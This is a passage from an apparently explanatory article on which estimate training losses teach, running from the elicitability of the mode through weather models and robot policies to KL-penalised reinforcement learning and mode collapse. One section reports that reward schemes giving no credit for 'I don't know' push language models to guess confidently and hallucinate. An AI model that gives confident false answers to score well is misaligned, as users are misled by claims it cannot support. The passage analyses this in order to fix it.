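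The proof relies on very thin peaks. Suppose a faint stamp suggests a 1 in 1,000 chance that the photograph was taken on one particular day 30 years ago. Spread over one day, that probability has a density of about 0.37 per year, more than twice the height of the peak at 10, so the mode moves to 30 even though only about one in a thousand such photographs would come from that day. A thinner peak could contain even less probability and still be the highest. So however many outcomes a learner has seen, it can't be sure that any of them was near the mode.

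A system can learn the variance indirectly, by learning the mean and the mean of the squares, which are both elicitable, and computing the variance from them. Dearborn and Frongillo (2020), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that the mode cannot be computed this way, however many intermediate quantities the system learns, as long as each is "identifiable". A summary is identifiable if some function of the report and the outcome averages to zero exactly when the report is correct. For the mean, that function is the error.

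Their shortest proof shows that the mode is not identifiable, and it applies to the photograph if we trim the two peaks so that they do not overlap. Suppose a suitable function existed for the mode. The full posterior and the reprint's curve both have their mode at 10, so the function for a report of 10 averages to zero over each. The full posterior is a weighted sum of the reprint's curve and the original's, so the function must also average to zero over the original's curve. That would put the original's mode at 10, but it is at 50. For the full theorem, Dearborn and Frongillo take a posterior with more peaks than intermediate quantities. They can then adjust the peaks' heights to make a different peak the tallest without changing any intermediate quantity.

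The mode is not elicitable even without rival peaks or extreme spikes. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved this for distributions with one smooth peak, which are common in practice. Their proof starts with a flat distribution over an interval and two points inside it. Two single-peaked curves, one with a slight maximum at the first point and the other at the second, can approximate the flat distribution as closely as one likes. A suitable loss would have to be lower on average for the first point under the first curve and for the second point under the second curve. As both curves flatten, these requirements force the two points to have equal average losses under the flat distribution. This holds for every interval that contains both points, and the rest of the proof extends it to show that the loss cannot be used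 to distinguish the two reports at all.

These theorems rule out a loss that elicits the mode exactly. However, *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) calls the mode asymptotically elicitable, because elicitable summaries can come arbitrarily close to it. One such summary is the midpoint of the most probable interval. The paper also defines a smoother version, in which credit for a near miss fades with distance instead of stopping at a fixed tolerance, and shows that it converges to the mode as the range of credit narrows. The paper uses these results to build a test of whether forecasts are rational as forecasts of the mode. The test performed well in simulations, even with small samples.

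The reply is sound, but it again requires choosing a width. If credit for an estimate of the photograph's age falls with its error along a normal curve, the best report switches from 10 to about 50 when the curve's standard deviation passes 5.2 years. A very narrow range has a different problem, because few outcomes fall close enough to count. Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 samples from a mixture of a narrow peak and a broad one and looked for the interval containing the most samples. In 1,000 repetitions with tolerances of 0.1 or less, the result was nearer to the correct, narrow peak only 424 to 447 times. They also count failures at tolerances of 0.25 and 0.5, but there the broad peak holds more probability within the tolerance. The test was also hard, because the two peaks differ in height by only about 3%. Dearborn and Frongillo acknowledge that estimators with good guarantees exist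 for distributions with a single peak.

### When the answers are separate

For a list of separate answers the obstacle disappears, because zero-one loss elicits the mode, and it is essentially the only loss that does. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, shows that if some mistakes are worse than others, there are always probabilities for which the best report is not the most probable answer. Suppose the photograph is an original with probability 0.6 and a reprint with probability 0.4, and a dealer has to label it. Selling a reprint as an original is twice as bad as the opposite mistake. Labelling it "original" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and labelling it "reprint" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the dealer should write "reprint" even though "original" is more probable. Gneiting quotes textbook authors who would be hard pressed to find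 an application where all errors are equally bad, and suggests that practitioners work with the probabilities themselves.

Zero-one loss is hard to train on even where it is the right loss, because a small change in a system's internal scores usually leaves its answer, and so its loss, unchanged. Developers normally substitute a convex loss that is easier to minimise. Nueve and Kimpara (2024) note in *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* that a single substitute guaranteed to lead to the mode needs about as many output dimensions as there are possible answers. That is manageable for a hundred whole-number ages but may be infeasible for large structured outputs. Systems with fewer dimensions can still find the mode when the evidence is not too noisy, but that assumption is least safe when the posterior has several strong candidates.

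## Which estimate does training on examples teach?

Most AI systems learn by supervised training, which lowers their average loss over many examples. Each example pairs an input with a target, the answer the system should give. Among examples with nearly the same input, the average loss is an expected loss, with each target's frequency as its probability. The system therefore learns to output the Bayes estimate for the loss function its developers chose before any user asked a question.

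Suppose a robot learns to steer from human demonstrations by minimizing squared error. Half the drivers avoided a certain obstacle by turning 30 degrees left, and the other half avoided it by turning 30 degrees right. Squared error is smallest at the mean, as derived earlier, so the robot learns to steer at 0 degrees, straight into the obstacle. If 60% of the drivers had gone left, the robot would steer 6 degrees left and probably still hit it.

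*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation, using four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes past the obstacles. Each network received one picture of the scene and output a whole path of 60 steps. The network that could output only a single path produced an invalid average on all four tasks and never reached the goal.

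### Mixture density networks

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) showed that how well a network predicts can depend on which variable it predicts, even with the same data. Bishop generated 1,000 pairs of numbers, t and x, from a wavy curve with some noise. A small network trained on squared error predicted x from t very well. Even a carefully tuned network predicted t from x badly, because a value of x in the middle of the range could come from three different values of t. Inferring a cause from its effect often poses the same problem, since different causes can produce the same effect.

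His second example was a robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. The network received a target position for the hand and had to output the two joint angles. The arm can reach many positions in two ways, with the elbow up or down. The two poses are mirror images, so averaging their angles straightens the elbow and the hand overshoots the target.

Bishop's remedy was to have the network output a whole distribution. A mixture density network describes its answer as a weighted sum of bell curves, and for each input it computes the weight, centre and width of every curve. For the arm, two curves with two-dimensional centres need eight output numbers, where an ordinary network has two. The loss for each example is

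loss = −log q(y | x)

where q(y | x) is the density that the network assigns to the target y. The loss is low when a curve with a substantial weight lies close to the target, so the network can place one curve on each pose. On 1,000 new positions, the typical (root mean square) error in the hand's position was 0.0578 for the ordinary network and 0.0053 for the mixture density network.

The arm still has to adopt one pose, so someone has to choose an estimate after training. Bishop describes two options, the centre of the tallest curve and the centre of the curve with the largest weight. He recommends the second for problems with a few distinct solutions, partly because sparse data can make a curve artificially narrow and therefore tall. This option is close to Bayer and Seljak's later estimator. The chosen pose can jump from elbow up to elbow down when the target moves slightly, which an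 average would not do.

### Blurred weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, the average of several possible outcomes is a blur. Five days ahead, the data may show that a storm is coming but not exactly where. If the forecast puts a sharp storm in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once where it predicted the storm and again where the storm occurs. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of a weak storm spread over the whole region has a lower squared error.

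Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation. Take a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecast that has correlation ρ with it and standard deviation s. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ

which is smallest when s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast shows only half the real variability. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, so their correlation is lower and they fade most.

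GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on squared error, shows the effect. Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the real variability at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter wavelengths. They then trained the model further with a modified loss that scores the amount of variation at each scale separately from its position, and they put the effective resolution of the new forecasts at 160 km. The two figures rest on different criteria, because the new model has slightly too much fine detail instead of too little, but storm forecasts clearly improved. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position in September 2022, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

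When Subich and colleagues continued GraphCast's training with absolute error instead of squared error, the forecasts became moderately sharper at medium scales but still lost fine detail. If a small storm is less than 50% likely to hit any particular town, the median forecast for every town is no storm.

The modified loss still yields only one forecast. Many recent weather models instead generate an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that should be as varied as the real possibilities. Developers commonly train them with a proper scoring rule, which is a score for stated probabilities that is best in expectation when those probabilities are the true ones. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) lists several models trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), including FourCastNet 3 and Huracan. If X and X′ are two independent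 draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, the score is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E stands for the average over draws and lower is better. The first term alone is absolute error, which would pull every draw towards the median. The second term gives credit for spread, in just the amount that makes the true distribution the best forecast. In the photograph example, a forecast that always says 44.2, the median, has an expected score of 17.8 years, and a forecast that draws from the posterior has 10.9.

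Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used this loss to train a Google DeepMind model called FGN, drawing two forecasts for every training case. Its CRPS was on average 6.5% lower than that of GenCast, the previous best model, and its forecasts avoided blurring even 15 days ahead. Its ensemble mean was also 5.8% more accurate than GenCast's. A user who wants the mean can therefore compute it from the ensemble, but can't recover the possible storms from a blurred average. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) describes another ensemble trained with a CRPS-based loss, apparently the first AI ensemble to simulate weather realistically at kilometre scale. FGN's successor, described by Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) in *WeatherNext 3*, now runs operationally and produces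 64 forecasts at a time.

### The price of a realistic picture

Software that restores damaged or blurred images must produce either a smooth average or a sharp guess. Suppose a digit on a blurred number plate is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, with white pixels counted as 0 and black pixels as 1. Where the two digits differ, the posterior mean is a grey 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 whichever digit is right. A digit drawn at random from the posterior is sharp, but its squared error at those pixels is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages 0.5, twice the error of the posterior mean.

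*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that the factor is always exactly two. Let m be the posterior mean, y the truth and y′ a random draw from the posterior. Given the evidence, y and y′ are independent and have the same distribution. Writing y′ − y as (y′ − m) − (y − m) and squaring gives

E(y′ − y)² = E(y′ − m)² + E(y − m)² = 2 × variance

The cross term disappears because the two deviations are independent and each averages to zero. For the photograph, a random draw has an expected squared error of 812, compared with 406 for the mean. The draw always gives a plausible age, but it comes from the wrong peak 48% of the time, compared with 40% for always answering 50.

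The restored images have more error, but as a group they have exactly the distribution of real images, so nobody could tell the two groups apart without seeing the blurred originals. Posterior means generally don't have this distribution, and grey smudges are easy to tell from real digits.

Forecasts can achieve this kind of realism without doubling the minimum squared error. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) treats twice the minimum error as an upper bound and describes the best compromises between accuracy and realism. In the weather example, suppose the quantity is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the best forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with it. That forecast has a squared error of 0.75. Doubling its deviations from the mean makes it as variable as the real quantity and raises the error to 1.0, while a random draw from the posterior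 has an error of 1.5. Over many forecasts, the stretched forecast looks as realistic as the random draw, but it always gives the same answer for the same evidence, so it does not show the remaining uncertainty.

A system's output can also be partly random. *PRISM* (2026) gives a formula in which an output with the correct mean and some random spread has the minimum squared error plus the variance of that spread. If the spread of such a generator collapses to zero, it therefore returns the posterior mean, even if its developers built it to produce samples. The paper reports that a posterior draw scores 3 decibels worse than the posterior mean, in the unit engineers often use for image quality.

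The greater danger of a realistic restoration is that readers can't see where it is uncertain. A grey smudge on a number plate is visibly unreadable, while a crisp 8 looks like evidence even if the system invented it. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) analyses such invented detail as hallucination and derives a trade-off in which more realistic restorations carry more uncertainty, and with it more squared error. That trade-off may be acceptable for a holiday picture, but the smudge is safer when the number plate matters in a criminal case.

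### When any mode will do

Unlike the number plate, the robot at the obstacle has two right answers, since it can go either left or right. It needs to avoid the average of the two routes, but it doesn't need to match how often people took each one. Many robots now run on generative policies, which turn random noise into an action and can in principle represent several modes. These often outperform policies trained by plain regression (predicting one action, usually under squared error), and a common explanation has been that they keep the modes separate.

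*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested that explanation on 28 common robot benchmarks. When regression used the same network designs as the generative policies, most of the difference disappeared. The generative policies were ahead by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as inserting a part.

They then replaced the generative policy's random action with the average of 64 draws. If the draws had fallen into separate modes, the average should have failed badly, but success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen and from 80% to 76% at hanging a tool. They also built a two-step policy that is trained on squared error and isn't designed to learn a distribution. It performed as well as the generative policies, so they attribute the generative policies' advantage to computing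 the action in stages, with a target for each stage and some noise during training.

Another of their experiments is more consistent with the old explanation. They collected new demonstrations from a deterministic policy, so no situation had two competing actions. The generative policy's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). That is a reduction of more than half, though Pan and colleagues call it slight. Hidden modes may explain part of the advantage on such tasks, though clearly not all of it.

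Datres and colleagues found that regression does so well on the standard tests because the demonstrations rarely contain several modes. They grouped the actions that followed similar observations and estimated the number of modes in each group. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.25 on five widely used benchmarks. On a task of their own, in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways, the estimate was 2.3 over longer stretches of movement. The regression policy averaged the two grasps and succeeded 0% of the time. Another policy, which had collapsed to one of the grasps during training, succeeded 85% of the time.

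Losing a mode is therefore much less harmful here than averaging, and restoring lost modes can even lower the success rate. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that standard diffusion policies (a common type of generative policy) sometimes lose demonstrated modes completely, and proposes a training method that keeps them. With this method, a real robot used its two hands equally often, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% at putting fruit on a plate and from 100% to 90% at putting a can in a bin. The extra modes may still be worth having, since a robot that has learned only the left-hand route is stuck when something blocks that route.

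### Cross-entropy keeps the whole distribution

Language models learn from a different loss, cross-entropy, also called log loss. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. The loss is −log q(y | x), where y is the token that actually came next. Bishop's mixture networks use the same formula, with a density in place of a probability.

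If the true probabilities are p(y | x), the expected loss splits into two parts:

Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. Using natural logarithms, log z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, so

Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 0

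and the KL divergence is this sum with its sign reversed. It is zero only when q equals p everywhere. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, and its optimum is the whole conditional distribution, with every mode at its correct weight.

Suppose the model only has to classify the photograph as "reprint" or "original". If it assigns them their true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, its expected loss is 0.67. The loss rises to 0.98 if it assigns "original" a probability of 0.9, and to 1.85 at 0.99. Zero-one loss would be the same in all three cases, because "original" has the higher probability in each.

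The same result holds for whole replies, because multiplying token probabilities adds their log losses. If one answer follows a question in 60% of the relevant text and another follows it in 40%, a model that minimizes the loss gives them those probabilities. These probabilities describe what people write and have the drawbacks that Wagner and Abend point out.

Bishop shows that a network trained on cross-entropy also learns an average of its targets, as it would under squared error. But with cross-entropy each class has its own target, 1 if it is the right answer and 0 if it isn't, and the average of those ones and zeros is the probability of the class. A network with a single output for the age of the print learns 34 years under squared error. If it had a separate output for every possible year, it would learn the whole posterior from the same loss.

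A model that has learned the posterior still needs a way to select a point estimate. In a language model, the decoding procedure and any later training, on rewards or on a numerical loss, determine which estimate is reported.

### Limited data and imperfect models

A model can reach the optimum only if it is flexible enough to represent the true distribution. If it can output only one bell curve, the best centre is again the mean, and if the curve's width is also fixed, log loss reduces to squared error. A mixture density network needs at least as many curves as there are distinct solutions. Language models have less difficulty representing the distribution at any one step, because they give each token its own probability.

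A continuous generator turns random noise into an answer, and a small change in the noise normally produces a small change in the answer. To produce two well-separated modes, the generator must either switch very abruptly between them or produce some answers that fall in the gap. Datres and colleagues proved a version of this and observed it in their navigation tasks. One generator succeeded on 99% to 100% of attempts with 2 or 4 routes, but on only 47% and 41% in the two tasks with 16 routes, although it had learned all or nearly all of the routes. Its invalid paths tended to lie between valid ones.

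The derivation above assumes each input comes up many times with different targets, but when data are limited, a detailed input may occur only once. Training loss is then lowest if the model gives that one target a probability of 1. A model learns that two answers are possible only by treating similar inputs alike, and there may be few similar inputs. Pan and colleagues note that covering a space of d measurements even coarsely takes 2^d points, which is over a million when d is 20. In their experiments, both regression and generative policies learned to switch sharply from one action to another as the observation changed. Similarly, a model could confidently give two nearly identical photographs ages of 10 and 50 because of a scratch or a crease.

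A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still be overconfident. Rasp and colleagues explain that a weather model adjusts the spread of its ensemble to its accuracy on the training data, which is better than its accuracy on new data. To widen the spread, they switch off random parts of the network separately for each forecast in the ensemble. During training, all the forecasts for a case have the same parts switched off.

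A model can also give the right probabilities for each answer separately but the wrong probabilities for combinations of answers. For instance, its draws might give the right probabilities for the photograph's age and for "reprint", yet often combine "reprint" with an age of 50. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found a failure of this kind in a diffusion model that forecasts sea level at eight places on the US East Coast. Its forecasts were better than random draws from past years at each place, but worse at capturing the relations between places. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, Howard and Barnes increased the training data from the equivalent of less than one year to 170 years. Forecasts ten days ahead kept improving at single locations, while the score for relations between locations stayed near zero.

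Their networks were small, and larger models may do better. FGN's loss scores each location separately, so it does not require the values at different locations to be consistent with each other. But FGN also beat GenCast on averages and maxima over whole regions. Alet and colleagues think this is because the same 32 random numbers drive all 87 million values in a forecast, which makes it hard to vary the forecast for one place independently of its neighbours.

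For a language model, the main weakness of log loss is that it barely penalizes small amounts of misplaced probability. If a model gives "reprint" a probability of 0.1% instead of 40%, its expected loss rises by about 2.1. If it spreads 1% of its probability over absurd answers, the loss rises by only 0.01. Training therefore corrects a missing mode much more strongly than a little nonsense. But the risk of nonsense grows with the length of the text. If every token has a 1% chance of being absurd, a random draw of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one absurd token.

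## Which estimate does reinforcement learning teach?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply, a grader assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to raise its average reward. Pretraining trained the model to match the probabilities of existing text, but reinforcement learning trains it only to score well, so the best policy (the model's probabilities over replies) depends on what the grader rewards.

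### A reward for being right

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Developers often use it for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. If the model gives the answer a, it earns 1 with probability p(a | x) and 0 otherwise, so

expected reward of a = p(a | x)

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward is 1 minus the expected zero-one loss, so the best answer is the mode. Suppose a photograph has a 0.6 probability of being an original and a 0.4 probability of being a reprint, and a model labels it "original" with probability q and "reprint" otherwise. The model's expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. Training the same model with cross-entropy would lead to q = 0.6.

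The best policy reports the mode, however weak it is. If the shares in the *Fight Club* example were a posterior, it would name Fincher, at 40%, every time and be wrong in 60% of such cases. With a hundred candidates at about 1% each, it would always name whichever was slightly ahead. Because the grader checks only the final answer, the relevant mode is the most probable answer, however it is worded. If the grader accepts near misses, the best answer depends on its tolerance, as it did under zero-one loss.

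The probability p(a | x) covers all the cases that the model cannot tell apart. If one photograph appears many times in training, the model can memorise the correct age and earn the full reward. The formula describes what the model learns to do with new photographs that look the same.

### Guessing, and a price for errors

"I don't know" also earns 0 under this reward, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this fact to explain why models still hallucinate, or make confident false statements, after training. They compare the models to students who guess in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for errors. When they asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

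Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers want good benchmark results and choose their methods accordingly. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking the user what an ambiguous question means.

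OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The models also differ in other ways, so abstaining may not explain the whole difference in errors.

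The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and score each question as follows: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has probability p, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) For the photograph, "original" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5, so the model should answer. At 0.75, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

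The penalty does not change which answer is best. The expected score rises with p whatever the threshold, so a model that answers at all should still give the mode. The scheme also ignores distance, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It penalizes a birthday that is one day off as much as one that is six months off.

Stating the threshold in the question matters because developers would otherwise have to guess how cautious to make their models, and no single model would do best under every hidden penalty. With stated thresholds, one model can do best at all of them, and testers can check whether it abstains more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring added to the main benchmarks, since a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. The model must still be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to be right, a skill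 that calibration rewards are designed to train directly.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, makes the same case against accuracy-based evaluation. It also argues that next-word pretraining creates pressure towards hallucination before any reward is involved.

### The KL penalty

A model trained on reward alone may drift into odd or incoherent text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Writing π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives reply y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability and R(y) for the reward, training maximises

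Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, write R(y) as β log exp(R(y)/β) and combine the two sums:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

The expression π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution and only needs dividing by its total, Z. Call the result π\*. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π\*. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, so the optimum is

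π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from this known result and ask what the optimum looks like when several answers are good. Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z and gives

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

The ratio of the two replies' probabilities is the reference model's ratio multiplied by e raised to the difference in reward divided by β. If the reference model assigns both replies the same probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that reply becomes more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other when β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting.

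The same thing happens in the photograph example. Suppose pretraining has taught the model the true probabilities, 0.6 for "original" and 0.4 for "reprint". Under a right-or-wrong reward, these are also the expected rewards, so they differ by 0.2. With β = 1, the best policy answers "original" 65% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so 92% of the time, and with β = 0.01 the odds of it answering "original" are about 700 million to 1. The model began with the right posterior, but its choice of answer now reflects almost none of that uncertainty, even though the optimisation worked correctly.

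The formula resembles Bayes' theorem, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) in place of the probability of the evidence. It would produce a real posterior if the reward were β times the logarithm of that probability, but a right-or-wrong reward does not have this form. When the reference model already reflects the evidence, the reward in effect applies the same evidence again, and a small β gives it very large weight.

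When two replies earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. For example, if a model is asked to name someone in a picture of four people, all four names earn a reward of 1. Training removes the wrong names, but if the reference model gives one right name 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, however small β is.

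If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which reply comes out ahead. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the first of two good answers has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model. The second has a reward of 1 but a log-probability of −5.95, which makes it about 6.7 times rarer. The two are equally likely at the optimum when

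β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The better-rewarded answer is more likely than the common one only when β is below that value. At β = 0.15, the common answer is 1.26 times as likely as the better-rewarded one. At β = 0.10, the better-rewarded answer is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

### Giving every good answer a share

Researchers call this concentration on one answer mode collapse when other answers are as good or still plausible. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that the optimum treats all good answers alike. They set a threshold for a good reply and pick an anchor z, the good reply that the reference model finds most likely. Every reply y at or above the threshold then receives

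R(z) + β (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

in place of its own reward. The less likely a good reply was under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π₀(y), and every good reply ends up with the same probability as the anchor. Replies below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

To test the method, they trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs, across a range of β values, ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With the modified reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and followed the required format just as well.

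The gains on harder tasks were smaller. On creative requests, the better of two versions averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of reply per request, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods, and it scored higher on a reward model not used in training. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. In a drug-design task, the method found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than a strong existing method at a lower quality threshold and 11% to 12% more at a higher one, with about the same variety of molecular structures.

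Equal shares suit the picture of four people, since all four names are right. They suit the photograph less well, because "original" is more probable than "reprint" and only one can be true. The method also gives equal shares to whole texts rather than to final answers, so an answer the model can word in ten ways could get ten times the share of an answer with one wording.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse or cause it?

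In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them. They point out that exp(R/β) is always positive, so any step with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum.

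The mathematics is correct, but a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. Juneja and colleagues use weights of 0.01 each for the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability out. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with both terms the optimum divides the reward by the sum of the weights, here 0.02. Suppose two kinds of faulty step were equally likely at the start. If one fools the checker 10 percentage points more often than the other, it is about 150 times as likely at the optimum. If one always fools the checker and the other never does, the first is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely, and the second would almost certainly never appear in a sample. Juneja and colleagues note that the policy concentrates on the best-rewarded actions as the weight shrinks.

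In the experiment with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the reference model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model preferred. But unless that preference was already extreme, they went further than the formula for the optimum predicts, so something in training seems to have added to the collapse.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse*, offer an explanation. They blame the objective of maximising expected reward, and study how it changes the probabilities during training. Let pᵢ be the current probability of answer i, and let aᵢ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. In an idealised model that follows the exact gradient,

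rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability, because a model learns more about answers it gives often. Two right answers have the same advantage, so the more common one gains probability faster.

Suppose a model gives one right name 40% of the time, another right name 20%, and a single wrong name 40%. If we follow the equation until the wrong name is down to 1%, the first right name goes from twice as likely as the second to about eight times as likely. The second right name falls to 11%, even though it was right every time.

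Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties. A KL penalty inside the objective adds a term that pulls the ratio between the two right names' probabilities back towards the reference model's, and at the optimum it is 2 to 1 again. With a small β the pull is weak, and training may stop long before it has had much effect. The two accounts are compatible, since GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training would end and Sinha and colleagues describe a pressure during training.

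Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. In practice, the model writes a group of replies to the same question, and the method divides each reply's reward by the share of the group that gave the same final answer. A rare right answer then counts for as much as a common one. In the idealised model, the logit of answer i (the score from which the model computes its probability) changes at the rate

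rᵢ − pᵢ Σ r

where rᵢ is its reward and the sum runs over all the answers. This is zero when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

For the photograph, the model learns the posterior itself, giving "original" and "reprint" probabilities of exactly 0.6 and 0.4 because those are their expected rewards. For the picture of four people, it gives each name a probability of a quarter. The method therefore suits both cases in principle, and it removes the difference between a right-or-wrong reward and cross-entropy. But an answer about the photograph sampled from these probabilities will be right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "original", so we still have to choose which answer to report.

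Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with several equally good destinations. In two dimensions, with four destinations, a standard method put most of its probability on one, while the new method found all four. The new method's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the standard method. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, with the distance falling from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method needs a way to tell when two replies give the same answer, which is easy for a number and hard for an essay.

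Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give a third diagnosis in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. KL divergence is not symmetric, and they argue that standard methods implicitly minimise it in the "reverse" direction, from the model to a target that favours high rewards. This tends to concentrate the model on one peak of the target, whereas minimising in the "forward" direction, from the target to the model, tends to cover them all. Responding to this general idea, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the one-peak tendency appears when the model is too rigid to match the target. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks in either direction, so whether it learns several peaks depends on whether the target has them.

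Li and colleagues' own derivation seems to support that answer. They treat the standard method as having no entropy bonus, so its target puts all the probability on the best-rewarded reply, and a model that matched it perfectly would collapse onto that reply in either direction. They replace this target with a softer one, which gives each reply in a sampled group a share of the probability that increases with its reward. The softer target may explain the benefit better than the direction does.

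Whatever the cause, the method outperformed the standard one on a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes. It scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for the standard method. On a version with pictures, it scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4%. Users want one good solution to these problems, so keeping several candidates during training can help even when the final output doesn't need variety.

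### When the people giving feedback disagree

For many requests no program can check the answer, and developers rely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual formula, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives each reply a a score u(a) and assumes that

probability that a is preferred to b = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

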